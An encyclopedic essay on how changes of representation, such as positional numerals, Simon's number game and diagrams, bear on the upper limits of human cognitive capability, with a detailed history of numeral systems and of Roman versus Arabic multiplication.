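# Upper limits of human cognitive capability, and what positional numerals and other changes of representation show about them

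## What a change of representation is, and the argument drawn from it

The upper limit of human cognitive capability is the most that a human mind can remember, work out or understand. Psychologists have measured parts of this limit, mathematicians have proved that no general method can solve certain problems, and philosophers disagree over whether some truths are beyond human understanding. The limit also matters to people who write about artificial intelligence, because how far a machine could surpass the best humans depends partly on how much better than them it is possible to be.

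The upper limit of human cognitive capability is hard to locate, because what people can do with a problem depends on how they write it down. Arithmetic is the usual example. Roman numerals are additive. Each sign has a fixed value and the reader adds the values, so XXVII is 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 + 1. The numerals now in general use are positional, so a sign's value depends on its place. The 2 in 27 stands for twenty, and ten signs are enough to write any whole number. According to the popular account, multiplying large numbers was work for specialists when people used Roman numerals and became schoolwork with positional ones, although the human brain had not changed.

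### Simon's number game

A simple game makes it easier to see what changing the form of a problem does. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who was also a founder of artificial intelligence, described the game in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be picked only once. The first player to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins.

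Played like that, with nothing but the numbers, the game takes some concentration. Now put the same nine numbers in a square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Each row, column and diagonal of the square sums to 15, which makes eight lines. There are also exactly eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9, so the winning trios are exactly the lines of the square. Picking a number therefore amounts to marking a cell, and the game is noughts and crosses.

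Here are the opening moves of one game in both forms. Ann plays crosses and Ben plays noughts.

| Move | With numbers only | On the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann picks 5 | Cross in the centre |
| 2 | Ben picks 9 | Nought in the middle of the left side |
| 3 | Ann picks 2 | Cross in the top left corner |
| 4 | Ben picks 8 | Nought in the bottom right corner, blocking the diagonal |
| 5 | Ann picks 7 | Cross in the middle of the top row |

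Ben has now lost, unless Ann blunders. On the square he can see at a glance that the top row and the middle column each have two crosses and an open cell, and that he has only one move to block them. With the numbers alone, he has to take each pair of Ann's numbers (5, 2 and 7), add it, subtract the sum from 15 and check whether the result is still free. The pair 5 and 2 needs an 8, which he holds. The pair 5 and 7 needs a 3, and the pair 2 and 7 needs a 6, both of which are free. After three operations on each of three pairs, he has learned only that he is too late. His mistake was taking the 9, and to avoid the trap he would have had to do sums like these several moves ahead.

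Operations of this size are *elementary steps*. Examples are reading a sign, recalling that 5 and 7 make 12, and writing a sign down. Counting these steps gives a rough measure of effort. A *representation* is the form in which someone holds a problem's information, in the head or outside it, and it determines which steps the person can take. Ben has the same information in both versions of the game, but when the square is in front of him, a look along a line replaces an addition, a subtraction and a check.

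### Two kinds of equivalence

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a solver can work out the same things from either. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, the same things are quick and easy to work out from either. Simon had already drawn this distinction during the "imagery debate" of the 1970s, when psychologists argued over whether the mind contains anything like pictures. According to Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, he hoped it would settle the debate.

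Larkin and Simon admitted that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise terms. How easy an inference is depends on which operations the solver has available and how fast those run, so they counted the operations as part of the representation, along with the data. The value of a layout therefore depends on who uses it. For most people, the list and the square in the number game are informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent. But a player who had memorised the eight winning trios would have much less use for the square, and a computer program that stored the trios would have none.

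Larkin and Simon measured the difference with a school physics problem. Three pulleys, two weights and some ropes hang in balance, and the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. Reaching the answer, 5 to 1, takes seven easy inferences. Larkin and Simon first wrote the problem as a list of short formal sentences and assumed a solver who searches the list in order for the facts each inference needs. That solver has to consider 138 elements in all. The last step alone takes 31, because its rule applies only if no other rope supports the second weight, and the solver has to check the whole list to confirm that.

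Larkin and Simon then gave each fact a location, as a drawing does, and let the solver's attention move from one location to a neighbouring one. The solver used the same physics rules and made the same seven inferences. At any point there were at most two neighbours to consider, and the three wrong turns that Larkin and Simon noted all failed immediately. The diagram removed most of the searching, and with it the need to keep track of labels such as "Rope x", but it did not shorten the reasoning.

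These counts come from a model with an assumed search procedure. Nobody timed people solving the problem, and a solver who indexed the list sensibly would need fewer than 138 looks, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than its size. Larkin and Simon also mention that everyone they had watched tackle the problem drew a sketch with pencil and paper.

Larkin and Simon thought that representation affects recognition at least as much as search. The peak of a curve is much easier to spot on a graph than in a table of the same coordinates. In one geometry problem they analysed, the solver has to prove that two triangles are congruent, but the wording mentions no triangles before it states that task. The triangles appear as soon as the solver draws the lines.

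People also have to learn recognition separately for each form of representation. Larkin and Simon wrote that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters, although the transcription loses almost no information. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Larkin and Simon's explanation was that a student who has not learned the rules for drawing conclusions from a diagram will find it largely useless. Ten digits must likewise be of little use to a person who has not also learned the multiplication table and a way of setting out the work.

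### Three things that "ceiling" can mean

If performance depends this much on form, a claim that human ability has a ceiling could be about at least three different things.

One upper limit is the *unaided limit*, the most a mind can do without external tools. Guzey's *Is anything inherently difficult?* gives the example of 43 × 17, which is a little annoying to do in the head, mostly because the solver has to remember 301 (7 × 43) while working out 430 (10 × 43), then add the two to get 731. With two eight-digit numbers, nearly everyone would lose track of the intermediate results.

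Guzey notes that 43 × 17 is trivial with pen and paper. The paper holds the intermediate results, each step is a single-digit fact, and the same procedure works for eight-digit numbers if the solver is patient enough. Long multiplication on paper therefore gives a lower bound on the *aided limit*, the most a mind can do with the best tools and representations anyone could give it. It does not show where the limit is, since there may be better tools, including ones nobody has invented.

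A *limit in principle* is a bound that no tool, training or amount of time removes. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player can force a win against an opponent who makes no mistakes, however clever the player is or however long they think. Ann won only because Ben made a mistake. The number game has the same limit because it is the same game, and rearranging the numbers does not change that limit.

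A person can therefore be right up against the unaided limit on some task and still be a long way below the aided one.

### The argument

The case of the numerals supports a general argument about ceilings. In steps, it runs:

1. Multiplying large numbers was once hard for nearly everyone, and specialists did it.
2. The brains that people are born with have not changed since then in any way that would explain why schoolchildren can now do it.
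3. The representation did change. People took up positional numerals and the written methods that go with them.
4. So the earlier performance did not show what those brains could do. It showed what they could do with the representation they had.
5. Present performance is also the performance of brains with the representations they happen to have.
6. So present performance may not show what human brains can do either, and the same caution applies to other minds.

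Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history, and historians can check them. Step 2 concerns only inherited equipment. Schooling changes something in a child's brain, but it would have done so in a Roman child's brain too. Step 4 is the key step because it treats performance as the joint product of a mind and a form of writing, so a poor result could be due to the writing. Steps 5 and 6 apply this to the present. The "may" in step 6 is important because the argument does not show that a better representation exists for any particular task that people now find hard.

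Of the three ceilings, the argument concerns the aided limit, and it opposes inferring that limit from current performance. A change of representation does not raise the unaided limit, since a modern schoolchild still finds 43 × 17 awkward without paper, and by definition it cannot raise a limit in principle. People can apply step 6 to other minds in opposite directions. A machine that does badly at a task may be using a poor representation of it, and humans who do worse than a machine may only lack a better one. Whether either inference is sound for artificial systems is a separate question.

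### Kay and Victor

The best-known short version of the argument is a saying from Xerox PARC, the research centre in Palo Alto where Alan Kay and his colleagues developed much of the modern personal computer: "Point of view is worth 80 IQ points." Kay recalled it in *Predicting the future*, an address to the Stanford Computer Forum that the magazine *Stanford Engineering* printed in autumn 1989. He traced the saying partly to Roman arithmetic, where by his account only geniuses could multiply two numbers. "We haven't gotten any smarter, we've just changed our representation system," he said, and added that inventing better representations is one of the main things computer scientists try to do. His remarks match steps 1 to 3 of the argument almost word for word.

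The slogan is older than this explanation of it. Krishna's post *Alan Kay's talk at Creative Think seminar, July 20, 1982*, which contains notes of the talk, includes it in a list of slogans with nothing about numerals. Kay also did not always mean the same thing by it. In Kay (2004), *The Power Of The Context*, his remarks on receiving an engineering prize, the 80 points stand for the effect of good surroundings, above all a research community that had made its members "incredibly better dreamers and thinkers". The number is a figure of speech. Kay offered no measurement on any of these occasions, and 80 points would be more than five standard deviations on most IQ tests, which set one standard deviation at 15 points.

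Michael Nielsen, in *A change of perspective is worth 80 IQ points*, takes the remark beyond arithmetic and concludes that intellectual capacities are not innate and that a shift of perspective can change them dramatically. This is a stronger claim than step 6, which is only that performance may not reveal innate capacity. As a modest demonstration, Nielsen planned to offer a dollar to whichever of two listeners stood up first on hearing the word "points". After a reader objected, he accepted that the listeners might follow the rest of the talk less well.

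Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces, says that before the 14th century everyone thought multiplication was an extremely difficult concept, fit only for a mathematical elite. Then Arabic numerals arrived with their place values, and it turned out that "even seven-year-olds can handle multiplication just fine". He attributes the earlier difficulty to numbers, which "had a bad user interface", rather than to the concept itself. Signal v. Noise's *Bret Victor thinks math needs a new UI* reproduced this passage when *Fast Company* profiled him. He told the story again in an interview with the journalist John Pavlus, which Durusau (2015), in *The Utopian UI Architect [the power of representation]* quotes, and there he described the people who could multiply as "official mathematicians". Neither Victor in these passages nor Kay in his address names a source for how hard multiplication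 used to be.

Kay's point is that people got no smarter. Victor argues that the task was never hard in itself, and he applies the same reasoning to the present. In *Kill Math*, Victor (2011) describes today's mathematics, with its symbols and rules for shuffling them, as the most efficient way of modelling quantities that pencil and paper allowed. He thinks most people are not comfortable working like that, and that the power to understand and predict quantities should not belong only to those with a "freakish knack" for it. In *The Humane Representation of Thought*, Victor (2014) says that written language, mathematical notation and information graphics have widened what humanity can collectively think. But he also sees a serious drawback in them, which is that they draw on only a small part of what human beings can do, because their inventors designed them for static media such as paper.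 If he is right, people who work with today's notations are in something like the position of the Romans in Kay's story.

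## Writing large numbers, from tallies to place value, to about 1200

Kay and Victor talk about multiplication. To multiply two numbers on paper, people first have to write them down, and some number systems take much more writing than others.

### How long a numeral gets

The simplest system is a tally, with one mark for each thing counted. Someone tallying 4,032 sheep at one mark a second would need over an hour.

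Grouping the marks helps the reader more than the writer. Pelland (2025), in *Compositionality beyond bases*, gives the example of 28 marks in groups of five. The reader counts five groups and three leftover marks, eight items in all, but the writer has still made 28 marks. A single sign for each group would help the writer too, but 4,032 would still take 806 signs for five and two single strokes, and a number twice as large would take about twice as many. Spoken numbers can have the same problem. In Kala Lagaw Ya, a Torres Strait language that Pelland discusses, six is *okosa okosa okosa* ("two two two"), and for anything larger speakers say *ras*, "a lot".

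Numerals become much shorter when the groups are themselves grouped. Ten ones make a ten, ten tens make a hundred, and each power of ten gets its own sign. Roman numerals do this and add signs for 5, 50 and 500, so 4,032 takes nine signs, MMMMXXXII. Written additively, the digits 0 to 4 in any decimal place take 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 signs, and 5 to 9 take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, an average of 2.5 signs per digit. (Shorter forms such as IV and IX bring the average down to 2.) If a number becomes ten times larger, its tally becomes ten times longer, but its additive numeral grows by only two or three signs on average.

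A positional numeral needs one sign per digit, so 4032 takes four signs. The additive numeral is about 2.5 times as long, however large the number.

| Numbers up to | Tally: most marks | Additive: average length | Additive: different signs needed | Positional: greatest length | Positional: different signs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 999 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 999,999 | 999,999 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
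| 999,999,999,999 | about a trillion | 30 | 24 | 12 | 10 |

An additive system needs new signs for every higher power, and its users have to agree on them. The Roman list that Pelland gives has seven signs and ends at M. With only those signs, a million is a row of a thousand Ms, and beyond that the numeral grows in proportion to the number, as a tally does. A positional system forms each higher unit by putting another 0 to the right of the previous one, so it can write units of any size without new signs.

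Grouping by powers made numerals exponentially shorter, while place value shortened them by a further constant factor and removed the upper bound. Place value accounts for less of that factor than it appears to from the table. The Greeks also used letters as numerals, with nine letters for 1 to 9, nine for 10 to 90, nine for 100 to 900 and an extra mark for thousands. They wrote 4,032 as ͵ΔΛΒ, which is three letters and a mark. The system is additive, but the numeral is no longer than the modern one because every digit of every power has its own sign. The system therefore needs 27 letters for the numbers below a thousand, and more signs or marks for each power after that.

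### Base 60 in Babylonian schools

The earliest evidence for place value comes from scribal schools in Mesopotamia, such as the one at Nippur, at the beginning of the second millennium BCE. Each place was worth 60 times the place to its right. *Bases, positions and computations* (Chemla, 2025) describes how scribes wrote the digits from 1 to 59 on clay with two signs, one for ten and one for one, which they repeated as often as necessary. Historians transcribe these numbers with points between the digits, so 4,032 becomes 1.7.12, for one 3,600, seven 60s and 12. On clay this number took eleven signs, two more than the Roman numeral, so place value did not make it shorter to write. But scribes could write a number of any size with the same two signs.

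The notation had no sign for an empty place. The number 3,612 is one 3,600, no 60s and 12, and unless the scribe left a gap it looked the same as 72, which is one 60 and 12. The notation also did not show absolute size, so a 1 could mean 1, 60, 3,600 or a sixtieth. In the school tables, 2 times 30 is 1, and so is 7.30 times 8 (in modern terms, 450 × 8 = 3,600).

This ought to have made addition very awkward, because people who add two numbers have to line up the ones with the ones. Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez (2025), in *What is the point of a base system?*, use work by the historian Christine Proust to explain why it mattered less than it seems. Scribes used place-value numerals to multiply and to find reciprocals, then converted the results into their ordinary measures, which had their own additive notations. In base 60, multiplying a number by 2 or by 120 gives the same digits, and a scribe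 who knew roughly how big a field was could tell which size of answer was right. An empty place in the middle of a number was a more serious problem, because 3,612 and 72 give products with different digits.

Scribes divided by multiplying by a reciprocal. The reciprocal of a number was whatever gave 1 when multiplied by it, so the reciprocal of 30 was 2, and to divide by 30 a scribe multiplied by 2. They learned a table of reciprocals by heart. For numbers outside the table they had a method that started from the last digits, which Chemla explains from a tablet with 21 such computations. To find the reciprocal of 2.13.20 (8,000, if the last digit counts ones), the scribe proceeded like this:

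1. The number ends in 3.20, which is 200. The table gives 18 as its reciprocal, because 200 × 18 = 3,600.
2. Multiplying 2.13.20 by 18 removes the factor 3.20 and leaves 40.
3. The table gives 1.30 as the reciprocal of 40.
4. Multiplying the two reciprocals, 18 and 1.30, gives 27, the answer.

As a check, 8,000 × 27 is 216,000, which is 60 × 60 × 60 and therefore counts as 1. The first step works because 2.13.20 is 2.10.0 plus 3.20, and both are divisible by 200. The rule that a number ending in 5 is divisible by 5 is the same kind of fact about base ten.

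The method depends on 60 having many divisors. It works only for numbers with no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Twenty-six of the whole numbers from 1 to 60 qualify. In base ten only 12 would, because the only allowed prime factors would be 2 and 5.

### Digit by digit in China

Chinese calculators also used place value, but they started with the highest digit. They laid out numbers with rods on a flat surface, in columns for ones, tens, hundreds and so on. *Mathematical Canon by Master Sun*, which one historian dates to about 400, contains the oldest surviving description. Chemla works through its multiplication method with 57 × 23. The calculator puts 57 in an upper row and 23 in a lower one. Since the 5 stands for tens, the calculator moves 23 one column to the left, making it 230. The calculator then multiplies this by 5, one digit of 23 at a time, building up 1,150 in the middle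 row. Finally, the calculator removes the 5, moves 23 back and adds seven times 23, or 161, to reach 1,311.

Division used the same shifts and gave the quotient digit by digit. To divide 1,311 by 23, one moves 23 a column to the left, making it 230, which goes into 1,311 five times with 161 left over. Then 23 moves back and goes into 161 exactly seven times, so the quotient is 57. The Babylonian method fails here because 23 has no finite reciprocal in base 60. The Chinese procedure works for any divisor, and it would work in any base if the person calculating learned a different multiplication table.

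Chemla concludes that these are two fundamentally different families of place-value numerals. Otto Neugebauer, a historian of ancient astronomy, had asserted without argument that decimal place value came from replacing base 60 with base ten. The difference in method is evidence against his claim, but it does not rule out borrowing, because people can adopt a notation and calculate with it in their own way. Calculations in a later base-60 notation did proceed along the sequence of digits.

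In both traditions, and in the earliest Sanskrit texts, the surviving procedures for place-value numerals cover multiplication, division and roots. Procedures for addition and subtraction appear only later. Chemla takes this as a sign that the notation and the methods of multiplying emerged together. This partly supports Kay's story, since place value seems to have been a tool for multiplying from the start. But place value appeared some three thousand years before Europeans began to give up Roman numerals.

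### The Sand Reckoner

People could express large numbers without place value. In *The Sand Reckoner*, addressed to King Gelon of Syracuse in the third century BCE, Archimedes set out to name a number larger than the number of grains of sand that would fill the universe. He was disputing both people who thought the number of grains of sand was infinite and those who thought it was finite but larger than any number anyone had named.

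Greek had names for numbers up to a myriad (10,000), so Greeks could count to a myriad myriads, or 10⁸. Archimedes called these the numbers of the first order. He made 10⁸ the unit of a second order, which runs to 10¹⁶, and continued this way to the 10⁸th order. Together these orders form the first period. Its last number, 1 followed by 800 million zeros, is the unit of the second period.

Archimedes began the estimate with a poppy seed. He assumed that a seed is at least a fortieth of a finger-breadth across and that the same volume of sand holds at most 10,000 grains. A ball one finger-breadth wide then holds at most 64,000 seeds, or 640 million grains, which he rounded up to a billion. Making the ball a hundred times wider multiplies its volume by a million, so a few such steps are enough to reach the size of the universe. To multiply such large numbers, he listed the series 1, 10, 100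 and so on, and proved that the product of two terms is also in the series, at the place found by adding their places and subtracting one. For example, the 7th term times the 10th is the 16th.

Most astronomers used "universe" to mean a sphere around the Earth that reached to the Sun. Archimedes put its width at less than ten billion stadia, taking the Earth's perimeter to be ten times the figure that others had tried to prove, and calculated that it would hold fewer than 10⁵¹ grains of sand. Aristarchus of Samos, who held that the Earth goes round the Sun, had proposed a far larger sphere of fixed stars. Archimedes calculated that this sphere would hold fewer than 10⁶³ grains, a number he called ten million units of the eighth order. He needed only eight of the 10⁸ orders in his first period to name it.

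The people who thought no named number could exceed the number of grains of sand were limited by their vocabulary, which Archimedes extended. His system ends at the last number of the 10⁸th period, which is 1 followed by 80 quadrillion zeros, while place-value numerals have no upper limit. But a notation without an upper limit is not always the shortest. Archimedes could name his last number in a single phrase, while writing it out in place-value numerals at one digit a second would take about 2.5 billion years.

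### Indian numerals and zero

The *Āryabhaṭīya*, by the astronomer Āryabhaṭa, is the oldest known Sanskrit work to describe a decimal place-value notation. In 628 another Indian astronomer, Brahmagupta, gave rules for calculating with zero. A number minus itself is zero, a number plus or minus zero is unchanged, and a number times zero is zero. He also held that zero divided by zero is zero, which mathematicians no longer accept.

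A mark for an empty place is enough to tell 4,032 from 432. Brahmagupta's rules go further and treat zero as a number, so a person calculating digit by digit can handle a column containing a zero like any other.

News of the Indian system had reached Syria by 662, when Severus Sebokht, a bishop there, praised the Indians' way of calculating with nine signs. He did not mention a tenth. The earliest known Arabic treatise on the system is by al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician in Baghdad. According to Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez, he introduced the nine digits and a sign for zero, along with procedures for a dust board, on which the user repeatedly erases and replaces digits. His readers already had finger reckoning, number words, letter numerals and a base-60 system that astronomers used for fractions.

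Some of these dates are firmer than others. Brahmagupta dated his own book, so 628 is secure, and historians also have good grounds for 662. The *Āryabhaṭīya* is usually dated to 499, but Chemla says only that scholars believe this. Al-Khwarizmi's treatise dates from about 820, and the Arabic original is lost. Chemla dates the earliest indirect evidence for place value in China, in *The Nine Chapters on Mathematical Procedures*, to the first century CE. The surviving editions of Master Sun contain changes from as late as the eighth century. The practice may be older than all these texts. People calculated on surfaces that they cleared afterwards, and no drawings of the Chinese rod numerals survive from before the tenth century.

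People who had positional numerals did not immediately see everything they could do with them. Al-Uqlidisi, writing in 952, is the first author known to have used decimal fractions, which seem an obvious extension to a modern reader, and he used them only for a few tasks. To increase 135 by a tenth, he wrote 135 again one place further down, added, and got 148.5, written as 1485 with the units place marked. Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez find the first consistent use of decimal fractions in al-Samaw'al, around 1150, more than three centuries after al-Khwarizmi. The aided limit with a given notation can therefore be well above what its users have managed so far.

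### Why there is no single ladder

A special issue of a Royal Society journal, published in October 2025, gives reasons to doubt that numerals progressed step by step from tallies through additive numerals to place value and zero, as the order of this section suggests. The articles by Chemla, Pelland, and Parkinson-Coombs and Núñez all appeared in that issue. In its introduction, *A solid base for scaling up*, Pelland, Greenhill and colleagues (2025) count close to 200 written notations, besides the number words of thousands of languages. They complain that researchers make sweeping claims about how numerals evolved and rarely test them.

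Researchers had not agreed on what a base is. The issue grew out of a workshop where they meant to compare data. In a post for the Royal Society, Bender, Pelland and colleagues recall that some participants classed a system as base 5, others classed the same system as base 10 or base 20, and a few said it was all three.

In the language of the Maipures, on the Orinoco, five is "one hand", twenty is "one man" and forty is "two men". Pelland proposes calling a number a base only when its powers serve as units for counting. By that test the Maipure number words have no base, since there is no sign of a special word for 5 × 5 or 20 × 20. This distinction matters for the length of number expressions because the exponential saving comes from powers.

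Many people, like the Babylonian scribes, used several systems and chose among them by task. Āryabhaṭa's book also contains a system that writes numbers as syllables, with the vowel giving the power of ten. Place value can be shown with the hands too. *Handy numerals* (Dudojć, Bender and Anceschi, 2025) describes a Chinese system of hand signs that assigns each power of ten to a particular finger.

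In the special issue, Pelland and colleagues also summarise a review which found that children learn number words more easily when the words show their structure. "Eleven" does not show that the number is ten plus one, and "fourteen" puts the four before the ten, the reverse of the order in 14. The reviewers warn that the effect of the words is hard to separate from the effect of how different cultures teach them.

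*Evolution of counting systems* (Bauer, 2026) gives some support to the ladder by identifying stages, from Near Eastern tokens that showed a quantity and a commodity in one symbol to abstract decimal numerals. Early abstract systems tend to have low upper limits, small bases or none, and only addition for building larger numbers. Later ones tend to be consistent and to have no upper limit. The comparison of lengths above supports this general direction, but it does not show that every people took the same steps in the same order. Bauer also notes that many languages with full decimal numerals keep features of the earliest systems.

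## Europe's change of numerals, 1200–1600, and how much easier it made arithmetic

A few Europeans knew the Indian numerals by the late 10th century, but hardly anyone in Europe calculated with them before the 13th. Europeans learned the numerals from Arabic speakers and came to call them Arabic. In 1202 Leonardo of Pisa, whom historians call Fibonacci, finished *Liber Abaci* ("Book of Calculation"). He had learned the numerals as a boy in Bugia, a port in what is now Algeria, where his father represented Pisa's merchants. The book opens with the nine figures and the sign 0, explains how to multiply and divide with them, and then covers prices, currency exchange and profit sharing.

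Few merchants could have read a long Latin manuscript, so most learned the new methods from teachers. By the end of the 13th century, towns in northern Italy had "abacus schools", where, despite the name, boys learned to calculate with pen and paper. Pupils usually started at ten or eleven and stayed for about two years. The chronicler Giovanni Villani estimated that 1,000 to 1,200 boys attended Florence's six abacus schools in the late 1330s.

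Some guilds resisted the new numerals. In 1299 the moneychangers' guild of Florence forbade its members to use them in account books and told them to write amounts out in letters. The usual explanation is fear of fraud, since a forger can easily turn a 0 into a 6 or a 9. The rule applied to records, so a banker could still calculate in Arabic numerals and then enter the result in letters.

Historians date the end of the change differently. Lengnink and Schlimm (2010), in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, place the replacement of Roman numerals between 1200 and 1500, and add that the exact reasons are still mostly unknown. Whitman (2025), in *Countless ways to count*, writes that Roman numerals predominated well into the 16th century, even among people who knew the new ones. The dates differ partly because people changed both how they calculated and how they wrote down the results,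 and a merchant could make either change without the other.

During those centuries many people calculated by moving counters on a marked board rather than with written numerals of either kind. A woodcut that Gregor Reisch published in 1503 shows one man working with written figures and another using a counting board. ThatsMaths' *Cumbersome Calculations in Ancient Rome* (2019) interprets it as a picture of the struggle between the two methods. PIMS's *How did the Romans Calculate?* mentions a German textbook by Adam Ries that still taught the counting board in 1550.

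### The merchant's son

A well-known anecdote about the period comes from *Number: The Language of Science* (1930) by the mathematician Tobias Dantzig. A 15th-century German merchant asks a professor where to send his son to study. The professor replies that a German university will do if the son only needs to add and subtract, but that he will have to go to Italy to learn multiplication and division.

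Dantzig wrote that he could not authenticate the story but told it anyway because he found it so typical of the time. Retellings often leave this out. There is no named merchant, professor or document behind it.

Some of the story fits what historians know. Italy had the better commercial schools, and German trading families sent their sons to Venice to learn the business. But the professor's answer is hard to believe. University students had been reading John of Sacrobosco's short textbook on the new numerals, which covers multiplication and division, since the 13th century, and German printers were selling arithmetic books to merchants by the 1480s. Even if a professor did say it, his remark would be evidence about where the good teachers were, not about whether ordinary people could learn to multiply.

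### 56 × 72 in both numerals

The stronger claim, which anyone can test with a pencil, is that Roman numerals made multiplication nearly impossible. O'Reilly's *Arithmetic Is Easy (But an Abacus Is Easier)*, for example, calls Roman multiplication "difficult" and division "close to impossible", though it adds that Romans did most everyday sums on an abacus.

In Arabic numerals, 56 × 72 goes like this:

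1. 2 × 6 = 12. Write 2 and carry 1.
2. 2 × 5 = 10, and the carried 1 makes 11. The first row is 112.
3. 7 × 6 = 42. The 7 stands for seventy, so write the 2 one place further left, and carry 4.
4. 7 × 5 = 35, and the carried 4 makes 39. The second row is 392, shifted one place, which stands for 3,920.
5. Add the rows: 112 + 3,920 = 4,032.

That took four products of single digits, some carrying and an addition.

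In Roman numerals the problem is LVI × LXXII. The solver multiplies each sign of one number by each sign of the other. LVI has three signs and LXXII has five, so there are fifteen products:

| × | L | X | X | I | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | MMD | D | D | L | L |
| **V** | CCL | L | L | V | V |
| **I** | L | X | X | I | I |

The solver then collects like signs, which gives MM DDD CC LLLLLL XX VV II, and exchanges small signs for larger ones:

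1. VV makes X, so there are now three Xs.
2. LLLLLL makes CCC, so there are now five Cs.
3. CCCCC makes D, so there are now four Ds.
4. DDDD makes MM, so there are now four Ms.

The answer is MMMMXXXII, or 4,032.

The Roman method takes longer, but no single step in it is hard. Every Roman sign is worth one or five times a power of ten, so the product of any two signs is 1, 5 or 25 times a power of ten, and the solver never needs to know products such as 7 × 6 = 42. The solver also has no carried digits to remember, because every sign stays on the page until the solver exchanges it.

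The problem 56 × 72 is fairly favourable to Roman numerals. ThatsMaths multiplies LXXXVI by XLI (86 × 41), first rewriting XLI as XXXXI because the method requires every sign to have a fixed value. Multiplying six signs by five takes thirty products, while the Arabic method still needs four. But C × M takes only one. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, point out that a round number such as 1000 is shorter in Roman numerals (M), and that round numbers may well be the ones people use most.

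Martin (2006), in *Arithmetical Calculation with Roman Numerals and the Abacus*, goes further. He holds that people can easily add, subtract, multiply and divide even large Roman numerals, in ways that match the usual abacus procedures, and that critics are wrong to blame the lack of a zero. The example supports him on zero, since 4,032 has no hundreds and its Roman numeral has no C or D. Large numbers are more of a problem, because the usual seven signs stop at a thousand and M × M is already a million. Romans and medieval writers had several ways to write such numbers, including a bar over a numeral to multiply it by a thousand. Martin calculates in a tidier notation, with one bar for each power of ten, which he says departs from historical practice, so he is partly defending an improved system that the Romans did not have.

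### Ten thousand simulated multiplications

Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices*, wrote computer models of the pencil-and-paper methods for Roman and Arabic numerals and counted the elementary steps: each sign read, written or deleted, each shift of attention and each fact recalled. They ran 1,000,000 additions and 10,000 multiplications, so their counts show how the two systems compare on average rather than in a single worked example.

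| Measure | Roman compared with Arabic |
|---|---|
| Signs in the numbers to be multiplied | about 2.6 times as many |
| Products recalled, multiplication | about 6.8 times as many |
| Signs read, multiplication | about 4.1 times as many |
| Entries in the multiplication table | 49 against 100 |
| Signs read, addition | about 30 times as many |

The first two rows are closely related. Each sign of one number is multiplied by each sign of the other, so if both numbers are 2.6 times as long in Roman numerals, they require about 6.8 (2.6 × 2.6) times as many products as in the Arabic method. The ratio stays roughly the same for larger numbers, as long as the Roman user has signs for them. Roman multiplication therefore takes several times as much work on paper, but it remains workable as the numbers grow.

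The Roman multiplication table, however, is smaller, with 7 × 7 entries for its seven signs compared with 10 × 10 for the ten Arabic digits. A learner of the Arabic table can skip the entries for 0 and 1 and treat pairs such as 7 × 6 and 6 × 7 as one fact, which leaves 36 products to memorise. The same shortcuts leave 21 in the Roman table, and those follow a simple pattern.

The figure for addition looks odd, because additive numerals should make addition easy. To add LVI and LXXII, the solver puts the signs together, sorts them into LLXXVIII, and exchanges LL for C to get CXXVIII, or 128, without needing to know that 5 and 7 make 12. But sorting can require reading the signs many times. If the solver goes along the row once for each of the seven signs, picking out first the Ms, then the Ds, and so on, the row is read seven times. It is also about 2.6 times as long as the Arabic digits would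 be, so sorting takes about 18 times as many readings as going through the Arabic digits once, not counting the search for groups to exchange.

An addition in Arabic numerals starts with the numbers lined up in columns, ones under ones and tens under tens. The writer has already sorted the digits, so the solver reads each one about once. Someone adding Roman numerals could also line up matching signs, and would then have far less searching to do. Much of the factor of 30 therefore comes from the layout of the problem, in the same way that the unsorted list caused much of the difficulty in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem.

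De Cruz and colleagues, including Schlimm and Neth from the simulation study, conclude that the Roman methods are no harder for a person to carry out than the Arabic ones. They take many more steps, but these put little strain on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. The Arabic methods were also refined over centuries to reduce the amount of writing, while Schlimm and Neth devised the Roman methods themselves, so a more practised Roman user might have found shortcuts.

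Schlimm and Neth simulated all these steps and did not time any people. Reading a V probably takes much less time than recalling 7 × 8, so 4.1 times as many readings need not make the calculation take 4.1 times as long. The counts are good evidence that the Roman method is longer, but only weak evidence of how much slower a trained person would be.

### What is on the page and what is in the head

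Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, explain how numeral systems differ by which information a reader can see and which the reader has to remember. They split a digit's value into a base value and a power. In 56, the 5 has a base value of five and a power of ten. A reader of Arabic numerals can see the power from the digit's position, here second from the right, but has to remember the base value because nothing about the shape "5" indicates five.

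Roman numerals largely show how many of each unit there are but leave the unit's value to memory. A reader can see that XXX contains three of something, but has to remember that an X is ten. Greek letter numerals leave both parts to memory. Fifty is the letter nu, whose shape shows neither the five nor the ten.

Zhang and Norman then break the multiplication of two digits into five steps. For the 5 in 56 and the 7 in 72 they are these:

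| Step | Example | Arabic | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the powers of ten | 1 and 1 | on the page | in the head |
| 2. Add them | 2 | on the page | in the head |
| 3. Find the base values | 5 and 7 | in the head | in the head |
| 4. Multiply them | 35 | in the head | in the head |
| 5. Attach the power to the product | 3,500 | on the page | in the head |

Zhang and Norman assume that information in the head takes more work to use than information on the page. They conclude that Arabic numerals are more efficient than Greek ones for multiplication, because three of the steps are external (use information on the page) with Arabic numerals and none are with Greek. (At one point they list the external steps for Arabic numerals as 1, 2 and 4, but by the rule they had just given, they should be 1, 2 and 5.)

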